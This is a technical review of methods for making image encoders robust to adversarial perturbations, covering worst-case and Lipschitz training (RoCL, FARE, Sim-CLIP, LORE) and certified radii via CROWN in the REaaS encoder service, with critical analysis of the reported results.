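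Searching for the worst case is risky during training because an encoder can lower its loss either by becoming less sensitive to perturbations or by making the worst ones harder to find. The loss looks the same in both cases. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

The search also takes a lot of compute. Each climbing step needs a forward and a backward pass, about as much work as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step attack multiplies training compute by roughly 11. Ten rounds of power iteration add about 1% to the training compute for Qu and colleagues' small encoder.

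### Putting the search into pre-training

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues added such a penalty to the pre-training of a variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (2020). A VAE learns without labels. Its encoder turns an image into a normal distribution with a mean μ and a spread σ for each feature, and its decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample of that distribution. A second term in the loss keeps these distributions close to a standard normal distribution.

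Cemgil and colleagues attributed the sensitivity of VAE encoders to this loss, which evaluates the encoder only at the training images. They built a small VAE with a finite list of possible inputs. For inputs absent from the data, the encoder's output didn't affect the loss, so it stayed at its random initial value. The decoder still became smooth, so good reconstructions are little evidence of a robust encoder.

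Their attack maximises the Wasserstein distance between the distributions for the clean and perturbed images, which is the cost of moving the probability from one distribution to the other. If the features vary independently, the squared distance is

‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖σ − σ′‖²,

or the ordinary squared feature distance plus a term for the change in spread. Training penalises a smoothed version of this distance and leaves the decoder's gradient unchanged. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) restates the method in Bayesian terms: the attack selects the worst distribution over perturbations, and training then raises the resulting pessimistic bound on the likelihood.

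To test the encoders, Cemgil and colleagues froze them and trained linear heads on clean images. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, they trained heads for 17 attributes and attacked them with 100 PGD steps and ten restarts. With the ordinary VAE, accuracy under attack was zero for every attribute. With the smooth encoder it averaged 43%, but it varied widely:

| Attribute | Ordinary VAE, clean | Smooth encoder, clean | Smooth encoder, attacked |
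|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8% | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| Straight hair | 79.1% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Blond hair | 92.4% | 90.7% | 53.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 95.7% | 33.0% |
| Smiling | 82.7% | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 81.1% | 81.6% | 0.7% |

The best results are less impressive than they look because the labels are unbalanced. Only about 2% of CelebA faces are labelled "bald" and about a fifth "straight hair", so a head that always predicted "no" would score about 98% and 79%, and no attack could change its predictions. The smooth encoder gave almost no protection for smiling and gender, which divide the images more evenly.

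Training on perturbations found by search improved robustness much more than training on random ones, which helped only a little. In testing, weaker attacks, such as 50 steps without restarts, typically left accuracy much higher, so a less thorough test would have overstated the encoder's robustness.

*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) also adds a worst-case penalty to the VAE loss, but measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two one-dimensional normal distributions with means μ and μ′ and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²). Dividing all the features and their standard deviations by ten leaves it unchanged but divides the squared Wasserstein distance by 100. An encoder therefore can't lower the KL penalty just by rescaling, as it can with the spectral-norm penalty. It can still lower the KL penalty by making its output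 noisier, though the reconstruction loss discourages this.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, applied the worst-case search to contrastive pre-training with a method called RoCL. RoCL builds on SimCLR, which resembles MoCo but takes its mismatched images from the current batch. It makes two altered copies of an image, then perturbs one to maximise the contrastive loss, which pushes that copy's features away from those of the other copy and towards those of different images. The encoder then trains with the perturbed image as an additional match. The attack has a useful gradient even without a random start, because the two copies already have different features.

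Kim and colleagues tested RoCL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 encoder and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, linear head | 91.3% | 0.6% |
| RoCL, linear head | 83.7% | 40.3% |
| RoCL, linear head trained on attacked images | 80.4% | 47.7% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.6% | 44.5% |
| TRADES, another supervised method | 77.0% | 48.0% |

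RoCL came close to the supervised methods without using labels to train the encoder. Training the head on attacked images, with the same frozen encoder, added 7 percentage points of robustness, so part of the remaining weakness was in the head. Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 40.3% to 39.7%. RoCL was also robust to perturbations it had not trained on. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, its accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 59.3% for supervised adversarial training.

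But accuracy under attack was much lower when the task changed. An encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-100 reached 73.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 18.6% under attack.

Kim and colleagues compared what the attack should maximise during pre-training. They call the contrastive loss the most effective choice, but the squared feature distance gave almost the same accuracy under attack (40.1%) and higher accuracy on clean images (88.4%). Cosine similarity gave only 9.3% accuracy under attack. A plain feature-distance penalty may therefore offer the better trade-off, at least at this attack size. Qu and colleagues later computed certified radii for classifiers built on RoCL encoders.

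### Repairing an encoder that already exists

Searching for worst-case perturbations throughout the pre-training of a large encoder would take a great deal of compute. FARE, the method introduced in *Robust CLIP*, and its successors Sim-CLIP and LORE instead fine-tune an encoder after ordinary pre-training. Their results therefore show how well the penalty works when added to a finished encoder, which may differ from how well it would work if applied from the start.

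CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image features similar to those of its text. It can classify images without any new training by comparing an image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. FARE minimises

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖₂²,

where f₀ is the original CLIP encoder and f is the new one. The target f₀(x) never changes, so the new encoder can't reduce the loss by shrinking its features or giving every image the same ones.

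The loss also controls the new encoder's own sensitivity. Suppose the largest distance between f(z) and f₀(x) over all allowed inputs z is r. The clean image x is an allowed z, so f(x) is also within r of f₀(x). By the triangle inequality, no allowed perturbation can then move the new encoder's features by more than 2r. This bound would be a certificate if r were a proven maximum, but FARE estimates r with ten steps of PGD.

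FARE needs a random start too, because f initially equals f₀. Without one, the loss would be zero and training would not change f.

*Robust CLIP* includes a theorem on why small drifts in clean features preserve CLIP's classifications. For the features t of any text,

|cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖₂ / max(‖f(x)‖₂, ‖f₀(x)‖₂).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cosine changes by at most the distance between f(x) and f₀(x) after each is scaled to length one. If both were divided by the same length, that distance would be their original distance over that length. Correcting for their different lengths adds at most the same amount again, which gives the factor of 2. If the original features have length 10 and move by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1, so the top class stays on top if it led by more than 0.2.

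The fine-tuning made two passes through the ImageNet photographs, without their labels, and took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The loss covered only the class token, the vector in which the transformer summarises the whole image. Including the other output vectors used more memory and did not help.

An earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP on attacked ImageNet images with their labels. *Robust CLIP* criticises it for fitting the features to ImageNet's class names and for leaving their lengths free to drift, which matters to systems that use the unscaled features. The table compares average accuracy on 13 other datasets, without training on any of them:

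| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's clear advantage is on clean images, where it beat TeCoA by about 7 percentage points at each perturbation size used in training. Under attack, TeCoA won one of the four comparisons by a wide margin, and the other three were closer. The averages also hide large losses, such as on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where FARE trained at 2/255 reduced clean accuracy from 62.6% to 25.4%. Training the encoder to stay close to the original features on ImageNet photographs evidently did not keep it close to them on images of a different kind.

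LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images, uses CLIP as its image encoder. With the original encoder, attackers could make LLaVA output a chosen sentence for every one of 150 test images. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, they never succeeded, even with 10,000 attack steps. *Robust CLIP* also reports that the attack was much less successful with 500 steps, which again shows how much a robustness figure depends on the search used to measure it.

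*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies a similar idea to VAEs. It trains the encoder on attacked images while preserving the original distribution of features, so that components built on those features still work.

### What Sim-CLIP and LORE changed

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. They argue that Euclidean distances become less informative in spaces with many dimensions and that direction captures an image's meaning better than length does. Their loss compares the clean features c and perturbed features p of the encoder being trained:

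−½ [cos(p, stop(c)) + cos(c, stop(p))].

Here "stop" means that training treats the vector as a constant. The original encoder no longer appears in the loss, so an encoder that gave every image the same features would reach the lowest possible value. The stop operation as written can't prevent this collapse, although Hossain and Imteaj say it does. The first term supplies the gradient through p and the second the gradient through c, so together they give exactly half the gradient of ordinary cosine similarity. The more likely reason training avoids collapse is that it starts from a fully trained CLIP encoder, makes small updates and passes through ImageNet only twice.

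Hossain and Imteaj report that LLaVA captions COCO photographs better with Sim-CLIP than with FARE. With encoders trained at 4/255, the caption score, which measures agreement with human descriptions, was 122.3 on clean images and 90.3 under attack at 4/255 for Sim-CLIP, compared with 119.4 and 83.5 for FARE. But *Robust CLIP* reports scores of 102.4 and 40.9 for FARE in the same nominal setting, and its attack reduced the original CLIP's score to 3.1, compared with 13.5 in *Sim-CLIP*. The attack in *Sim-CLIP* therefore appears to be weaker, and the higher scores don't show that the encoder would withstand the stronger one.

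Accuracy on six classification datasets is a better basis for comparison, because the figures for FARE nearly match those in *Robust CLIP*. Under attack, Sim-CLIP averaged 24.4% and FARE 24.0%, though FARE was ahead on two of the six datasets.

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) kept FARE's attack and loss but addressed the effect on clean images. The paper found that with large training perturbations, such as 8/255 or 10/255, FARE's clean accuracy dropped sharply early in fine-tuning and did not fully recover. Adding a fixed-weight penalty on clean feature drift helped but greatly reduced robustness.

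LORE turns this penalty into a constraint. It minimises FARE's loss subject to

‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖₂² ≤ ρ‖f₀(x)‖₂²

for almost every image. The parameter ρ sets how far clean features may drift relative to their length. With ρ = 0.01, they may move by 10% of their length.

A small second network enforces the constraint by assigning each image a weight for its clean drift. After several updates to the encoder, one update to this network raises the weights of images whose drift exceeds the limit and lowers the other weights, so training can concentrate on the images that have drifted too far. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that separate weights for each image worked much better than a single shared weight.

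With ρ = 0.1, clean accuracy remained stable even at 10/255. Across the settings compared, LORE reached higher robust accuracy than the fixed penalty at similar or better clean accuracy. Raising ρ increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy.

The theorem in *Robust CLIP* implies that the constraint also limits the change in any cosine similarity to 2√ρ. At ρ = 0.1 this limit is 0.63, which is too large to guarantee much about which class ranks first. The method does not strictly enforce the constraint either, because it learns the weights from training images and solves the problem only approximately.

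*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, a successor from 2026, fine-tunes two public encoders on attacked images. One part of the loss uses labels, and the other penalises changes the attack makes to the pattern of an image's cosine distances to other images. The defender also trains a third encoder on clean local images, and the system chooses between the encoders based on each one's confidence.

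For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with 11 different methods, average clean accuracy on traffic signs rose from 79.2% to 94.5%. On CIFAR-10, the average barely changed, from 93.3% to 93.6%. With one pre-training method, accuracy there fell by 3.8 percentage points, so "zero sacrifice" holds only on average. Much of the gain on traffic signs probably comes from the third encoder, whose training data included such signs. This setting assumes that attackers work only from the public encoder, which makes them easier to resist than attackers who can compute gradients through the whole combined system.

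### Sampling noise instead of searching

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, avoid the expensive search and penalise the encoder from the start of training. For each training image xᵢ, they add Gaussian noise to get a neighbour yᵢ and compute

max(0, ‖f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ)‖₂² − L²‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖₂²).

The penalty is zero if the encoder stretches the distance between the two images by at most L, a limit chosen in advance. Beyond L, it grows with the excess. Computing it takes one extra forward pass per batch. Khan and colleagues add the penalty, with weight λ, to the cross-entropy loss of a supervised classifier. They then freeze the encoder and compare three heads. Two are linear, and the third, GLVQ, stores one prototype image per class and assigns each input to the class whose prototype is nearest in feature space.

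They set L to 0.032 and λ to 10, and trained small encoders with two or three convolutional layers. On MNIST digits, the penalised encoder with a GLVQ head kept 52.9% accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.20. The same attack reduced the accuracy of every classifier on an unpenalised encoder to nearly zero. The penalty did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 98.4% with the linear head trained alongside the encoder, compared with 98.2% without the penalty.

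The benefits were smaller on colour images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with the same kind of head fell from 79.0% to 76.3%. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the GLVQ classifier was 0.194 with or without the penalty, whereas on MNIST the penalty had raised it from 1.57 to 2.93. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 73.2% to 65.2%. Khan and colleagues report clear gains against small perturbations for the linear heads on these datasets in their results section, but say in their discussion that only MNIST improved.

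They also measured how often the encoder broke the chosen limit. The table gives the share of sampled pairs in violation at the end of training, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Penalty weight λ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% (98.5%) | 100% (78.1%) | 98% (76.4%) |
| 10 | 25% (98.3%) | 95% (75.5%) | 55% (66.5%) |
| 100 | 4% (98.1%) | 40% (67.0%) | 13% (30.7%) |

Even the largest weight never eliminated the violations, and it cut accuracy on Imagenette by more than half. At λ = 10, the average stretch was 0.028 on MNIST, just below the limit, and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, about 2.5 times the limit.

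The worst-case stretch must be considerably larger than the average stretch under random noise, because random noise rarely points in a damaging direction. An encoder with 16 features can respond to at most 16 independent directions around an image, out of 784 for a digit, one per pixel. If the encoder is roughly linear over the range of the noise, its largest stretch is at least √(784/16) = 7 times its average stretch. For the MNIST encoder, that gives at least 0.20, six times the chosen limit. For the CIFAR-10 encoder, with 64 features and 3,072 input values, it gives at least 0.56, about 17 times the limit.

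These estimates also cast doubt on Khan and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training never stretches distances by more than about 0.7. They based it on the penalty almost vanishing when they set L to about 0.7 or more, but that result shows only that sampling noise rarely uncovers a larger stretch.

Using the composition rule to divide a head's feature-space radius by the chosen L could therefore greatly overstate the safe perturbation size. Khan and colleagues say that the result is not a certified radius, and that the robustness they report is empirical because sampling does not guarantee that the limit holds.

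A faulty search can easily exaggerate robustness. In early tests, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. This gave the attack a misleading gradient and made the classifiers look much more robust than they were. The corrected tests used one random start per attack. Khan and colleagues leave AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, to future work. They cite an earlier study in which AutoAttack found lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 defences, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

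## How is a classifier certified when the encoder stays on a server?

When the encoder runs on a provider's server, the client can certify its own head in feature space, because it trained the head. Converting the result into an input-space radius depends on the encoder's weights, which only the provider can see. In REaaS, the service Qu and colleagues designed, the client therefore does the certification and the provider does the conversion.

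An ordinary encoder service accepts an image and returns only its feature vector, so a client cannot propagate bounds through the whole classifier. The client could still use randomised smoothing, but it would have to send the server every noisy copy of every image.

### Two interfaces

REaaS keeps the ordinary interface, the Feature-API, and adds a second one, the F2IPerturb-API (F for feature, I for input). The second interface takes an image x and a feature-space radius R_F. It returns an input-space radius R such that no perturbation shorter than R can move the features by R_F or more. Qu and colleagues describe three steps for a test image:

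1. The client sends the image to the Feature-API and receives f(x).
2. The client certifies its own head at f(x), by bound propagation or smoothing, and obtains R_F.
3. The client sends the image and R_F to the F2IPerturb-API and receives R.

The provider never sees the head, only one number about it per image.

A provider could instead publish an upper bound L on its encoder's Lipschitz constant and let clients compute R_F/L themselves. But L must hold for every input, whereas the F2IPerturb-API bounds feature movement only around the client's image.

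### How the server finds the radius

The server would ideally return the largest r for which

max over ‖δ‖₂ < r of ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂ < R_F.

In practice it uses an upper bound on that maximum and looks for the largest radius that passes. It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and repeats four steps:

1. *Pick a radius.* It takes the midpoint ρ of the current range.
2. *Bound each feature.* For each feature i, CROWN finds two linear functions of the input. Within distance ρ of x, one never exceeds the feature and the other never falls below it.
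3. *Find the extremes.* Over the ball, a linear function with coefficient vector a varies by at most ρ‖a‖₂ from its value at x. Subtracting f_i(x) from the lowest and highest possible values gives L_i and U_i, which bound the change in feature i.
4. *Test.* If √Σ max(L_i², U_i²) < R_F, the radius passes and the search continues in the upper half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the lower half.

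The search stops once the range is no wider than 0.001, which takes 14 rounds, and the server returns the lower end.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the method used in step 2. A ReLU neuron is already linear if its input stays positive or stays negative. If its input can range from a negative l to a positive u, CROWN bounds the output from above with the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and from below with either zero or the input itself, whichever leaves the smaller gap. It then works back from the feature to the image, replacing each activation with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight that multiplies it. Because l and u depend on the radius ρ, each round has to recompute the lines.

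The one-input encoder f(t) = max(0, 10(t − 0.1)) illustrates the search. Suppose the client's input is t = 0 and R_F is 0.5. For any ρ above 0.1, the neuron's input ranges from −1 − 10ρ to 10ρ − 1. The lower line is zero, so L = 0, and the upper line peaks at U = 10ρ − 1. The test passes as long as ρ is below 0.15. This limit is exact because f(0.15) = 0.5, which equals R_F. Dividing R_F by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, 10, would certify a radius of only 0.05.

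If the client's images are not the size the encoder expects, the server rescales them. Bilinear interpolation is linear, so the server treats it as an extra first layer, and R then applies to the client's original image. Rescaling can make radii look better than they are. When Qu and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 64 by 64, the ACR with CROWN rose from 0.138 to 0.303. Most of that increase is a change of units, because the larger images have four times as many values, so the same change to every value has twice the ℓ2 length.

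### Why a loose bound is still safe

The server returns either zero or a radius that has passed the test. If an upper bound on the movement is below R_F, the true movement is too, so the head's label can't change. A radius that fails may still be safe, but the server moves on to smaller ones. A loose bound therefore shrinks the client's certified radius without producing a false certificate.

If the client found R_F by smoothing, R_F has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in the experiments of Qu and colleagues). The conversion to an input-space radius is deterministic and adds no chance of error.

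### Tight for each feature, loose for all of them together

For an encoder with a single linear layer, Qu and colleagues prove that CROWN's bounds on each feature are exact. The combined test can still be far from exact, because it assumes that one perturbation can push every feature to its extreme at once. They do not work out how large this error can be, but the answer follows from their formulas.

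Take a linear encoder f(x) = Wx whose 256 rows each have length one and are at right angles to one another. A perturbation of length ρ changes feature i most when it points along row i, and then changes it by ρ. So L_i = −ρ and U_i = ρ for every feature, and the test computes

√(256 · ρ²) = 16ρ.

But a perturbation along row i leaves the other 255 features unchanged. The spectral norm of W is 1, so no perturbation of length ρ can move the feature vector by more than ρ. The test overstates this movement by a factor of √256 = 16. With R_F = 0.8, it certifies a radius of 0.05, while dividing R_F by the spectral norm gives the exact radius, 0.8.

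For any linear encoder, the test multiplies ρ by the Frobenius norm of W, while the true maximum movement is ρ times the spectral norm. The two norms are equal if all the features respond to the same direction in the input. The Frobenius norm is √d times the spectral norm if d features respond equally strongly to d perpendicular directions.

This creates a mismatch with the pre-training penalty, which targets the spectral norm. Suppose W has one singular value of 2 and 255 singular values of 1. Lowering the 2 to 1 halves the spectral norm but reduces the Frobenius norm only from 16.1 to 16, so the server's certificate would barely improve. A provider could avoid the problem by computing the layers' spectral norms accurately, dividing R_F by their product as well, and returning the larger of the two radii. Both radii are valid, and the second takes almost no extra computation per query.

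The loss in the experiments was probably much smaller than 16-fold. When Qu and colleagues gave a client full access to the encoder, CROWN could bound the class scores of the encoder and head together, without the combined test. This raised ACR by only 11% to 14% on the three datasets they tried. The reason may be that the trained encoder's features mostly move together, or that the looseness of CROWN's bounds inside the encoder matters more. A client willing to upload its head could get the same improvement while the encoder stayed secret.

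### Smoothing the features instead of the image

A client that prefers randomised smoothing can use it with either kind of service, but the two versions certify different classifiers.

With an ordinary service, the client adds noise to the image, sends each noisy copy to the server, applies the head to the returned features, and takes a vote over the predictions. Because the noise passes through both the encoder and the head, σ·Φ⁻¹(p) is already a radius in input space, and certification requires no knowledge of the encoder's sensitivity.

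With REaaS, the client fetches f(x) once, adds noise to that vector on its own computer, and takes a majority vote over the head's predictions on the noisy vectors. The client also trains its head on noisy features without further queries. The radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) is in feature space, so the server has to convert it to a radius in input space. The input-space radius depends on how well the server can bound the encoder's sensitivity.

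Features have no fixed scale, so the same σ is not comparable between the two cases. Qu and colleagues therefore tried five values from 0.125 to 1 with each service and compared the best results.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) had already introduced PixelDP, which adds noise after one of the network's layers, in proportion to the sensitivity of the layers before it. The guarantee extends to everything computed after the noise, as long as no information bypasses it. REaaS meets this condition because its head receives only the features.

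In PixelDP, training tends to increase the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, until the noise is too small for the guarantee to hold. PixelDP therefore holds that sensitivity fixed throughout training. This isn't necessary with a frozen encoder, because training the head can't change the encoder's sensitivity. Multiplying the layers' bounds also gives a loose overall bound, so PixelDP recommends adding the noise early. REaaS adds it after the whole encoder, where sensitivity is hardest to bound, and relies on CROWN's bounds around each image to make this workable.

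A loose sensitivity bound can make such a defence fail. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) ported PixelDP to transformers and kept PixelDP's original sensitivity bound for the layer that cuts an image into patches. The ported defence failed, and the paper attributes this to the bound being larger than the layer's exact sensitivity.

### Queries and computing time

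The savings over smoothing the image are large. Qu and colleagues trained each head for 25 epochs and used 100,000 noisy copies per test image:

| | Ordinary service, smoothing the image | REaaS, smoothing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per training image | 25 | 1 |
| Queries per test image | 100,000 | 2 |
| Server time per test image | About 73 seconds | About 1 second |

The ordinary service needs 25 queries per training image because the client adds fresh noise in every epoch. Even at one byte per colour value, 100,000 copies of a 32 by 32 image take up about 307 megabytes, so a phone or small sensor could hardly use this method. REaaS needs the same two queries per test image when the client certifies its head by bound propagation, which the ordinary service doesn't allow.

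A client of the ordinary service could send fewer copies. With 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, the ACR on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.157 to 0.148. REaaS would still need 5,000 times fewer queries, but its advantage in server time would shrink to roughly sevenfold. With 100 copies, the ACR fell to 0.091.

The one-second figure for REaaS applies to a small encoder. The time for a feature query is proportional to the number of weights, but CROWN's running time grows as T²M³, where T is the number of layers and M is the width of the widest one. Doubling the depth therefore quadruples the running time, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. To bound each layer, CROWN works back through all the layers before it, so the number of steps grows as T². Each step multiplies matrices of up to M by M entries, which takes about M³ operations.

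Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 22 seconds per image on one processor core to certify a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, and 72 seconds for six layers of 2,048. The widest layer in Qu and colleagues' encoder has 16,384 outputs, but that layer is a convolution, so most entries in its matrix are zero and the computation takes much less work than the formula suggests. The first layer of ResNet-50, a common image encoder, has 802,816 outputs, or 49 times as many. If the time grew with the cube of the width, the extra width alone would increase a one-second computation to more than a day.

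### Trusting the server

The client can't verify the radius it receives. A provider could return one that is too large, through a bug or to make its encoder look good. It could also update the encoder between the two queries, and the radius would then no longer apply to the features the client had certified. The client can catch some errors by sending perturbed images to the Feature-API. If a perturbation shorter than R moves the features by R_F or more, the certificate is false, but failing to find such a perturbation doesn't prove that the certificate is correct.

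Cryptography can make the calculation checkable without publishing the weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the provider from swapping them later. It then runs CROWN normally and proves that each step followed from the committed weights.

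PANDA keeps the proof short by leaving searches out of it. With a ReLU neuron, for example, the provider proves only that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the range and that the lower line is one of the allowed choices. For a network with 2.9 million weights, producing a proof took just under four minutes and checking it took about ten seconds.

PANDA can prove upper bounds on any linear combination of a network's outputs. A provider could therefore use it to prove L_i and U_i for each feature, and the client could do the final test itself. The provider would run the binary search privately and prove only the last radius. Several gaps remain, though:

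- PANDA covers ℓ∞ perturbations, whereas REaaS uses ℓ2. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so the proof would be valid, but for a linear feature of a small colour image the bounds could be up to 55 times too wide.
- The proof applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers, and Zhong and colleagues checked the effect of rounding only by experiment.
- Their tests used fully connected networks with at most about 3,000 hidden neurons. Qu and colleagues' encoder has about ten times as many.
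- For simplicity, they implemented versions of the protocols that don't yet hide the private data. They expect the full versions to slow down proving by only a small constant factor.

The client also has to trust the provider with its images, which may include faces or medical scans. Qu and colleagues leave this problem to future work. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with SecureCROWN, in which the client and provider jointly run CROWN on data split into random-looking shares. The client learns the final bound without revealing its image or seeing the provider's weights. In the paper's tests on fully connected ReLU networks of up to ten layers of 200 neurons, SecureCROWN always reached the same verdict as ordinary CROWN and took between 0.1 and 200 seconds.

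SecureCROWN protects the client's image but assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so it gives no protection against a provider that cheats. PANDA detects cheating but requires both sides to know the image. A client who wants to keep the image private and detect cheating would need a method that combines the two.

### Does the extra interface help thieves?

*Can't Steal? Cont-Steal! Contrastive Stealing Attacks Against Image Encoders* (2023) describes how attackers can copy a commercial encoder by training their own network to reproduce the features it returns. This might be easier if the provider also returns radii.

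Qu and colleagues tested this with an existing attack, StolenEncoder. They queried an encoder pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet with 10,000 images from another dataset and trained a copy to match its features. In an extended version of the attack, they also requested a radius R for each image, using a random R_F between 0.01 and 0.5. They added a random perturbation of length R to the image and penalised the copy if its features moved by more than R_F.

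A CIFAR-10 classifier built on the ordinary copy was 62.3% accurate. With the extra penalty, accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 63.4%, depending on the penalty's weight, even though the extended attack made twice as many queries. The radii evidently helped this attack little, if at all.

That is limited reassurance, because the extended attack uses the radii poorly. The penalty is computed only on random perturbations, so a copy could satisfy it almost everywhere and still be much more sensitive than the original. A better attacker might query the same image with many values of R_F and trace how the server's bound grows with the radius.

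The radius that the new interface returns can carry information about the encoder's weights that the features don't, so Qu and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that an attacker could learn as much by calling the Feature-API many times. Repeated calls can give an estimate of how far the features move, but the radius comes from CROWN's bounds, which depend on the weights. Two encoders that compute exactly the same function with different weights can therefore return different radii.

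### Counting words instead of measuring distances

Qu and colleagues also adapted the service to text. An attacker may replace words with synonyms from a fixed list, and the radius is the number of words the attacker can replace without changing the label. The server searches over whole-number radii and applies the same test to the features.

Only the calculation of L_i and U_i changes. It uses an extension of CROWN from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). CROWN's linear bound on a feature is a sum with a separate term for each word, so the server can calculate how much each word's most damaging synonym would change the bound, then find the worst choice of at most r words. For example, if the most damaging substitutions for three words would raise the upper bound by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, two substitutions can raise it by at most 0.8.

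Qu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, on SST-2, a dataset of labelled sentences from film reviews. They then trained a logistic regression head on IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, and certified it with CROWN. The ACR was 2.517 words, with one query per training text and two per test text.

This result is not evidence for or against the spectral-norm penalty. Qu and colleagues say they trained the encoder with supervised learning and don't mention the penalty. The product of layer norms also doesn't apply directly to an LSTM, which multiplies some of its internal signals together and so isn't a chain of linear layers and activations. Qu and colleagues report no second encoder for comparison and no accuracy on the unaltered reviews.

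How Qu and colleagues trained the LSTM could greatly affect how many words they could certify it against. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, an ordinarily trained LSTM classified 84.9% of SST-2 sentences correctly, but the verifier could certify at most 0.6% of them against a single substitution. After training that directly minimised a certified bound on the loss, clean accuracy was 79.4% and certified accuracy was 76.6%, even with six substitutions. Qu and colleagues used that paper's public code but don't say which kind of training they chose. If they chose certified training, it could account for much of the 2.5-word radius.

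## How much certified robustness does the spectral-norm penalty add?

In the image experiments of Qu and colleagues, adding the penalty to pre-training increased the average certified radius (ACR) by a factor of 6 to 45. These ratios apply when a client certifies its head in feature space and the server converts the result into an input-space radius, which requires a proven bound on the encoder's sensitivity. A client that adds noise to the image itself does not need this bound. With that method, an encoder pre-trained without the penalty came close to the penalised encoder's ACR on most datasets. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making the encoder easier to certify by bound propagation.

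### The main comparison

Every image experiment used the same five-layer encoder. It has about 550,000 weights, 95% of them in its dense layer, while ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights in total. Qu and colleagues pre-trained the encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes, or on the 100,000 unlabelled photographs in STL10. They then froze it and trained a head with two hidden layers for each of the other datasets, including SVHN, a set of house-number digits cut from street photographs. They scaled all images to 32 by 32 pixels.

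They certified each head with CROWN or with randomised smoothing of the features. For smoothing, they tried five noise levels and kept the one with the highest ACR. The table compares plain pre-training, pre-training on attacked images and pre-training with the penalty. Without labels, the plain method is MoCo and the attack-based method is RoCL. With labels, the two are ordinary supervised learning and adversarial training.

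| Pre-training | Task | CROWN: plain | CROWN: attacks | CROWN: penalty | Smoothing: plain | Smoothing: attacks | Smoothing: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, no labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.138 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.171 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, no labels | SVHN | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.258 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.275 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, no labels | STL10 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.143 |
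| STL10, no labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.139 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.173 |
| STL10, no labels | SVHN | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.272 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.278 |
| STL10, no labels | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.174 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.172 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, labels | SVHN | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.268 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.292 |
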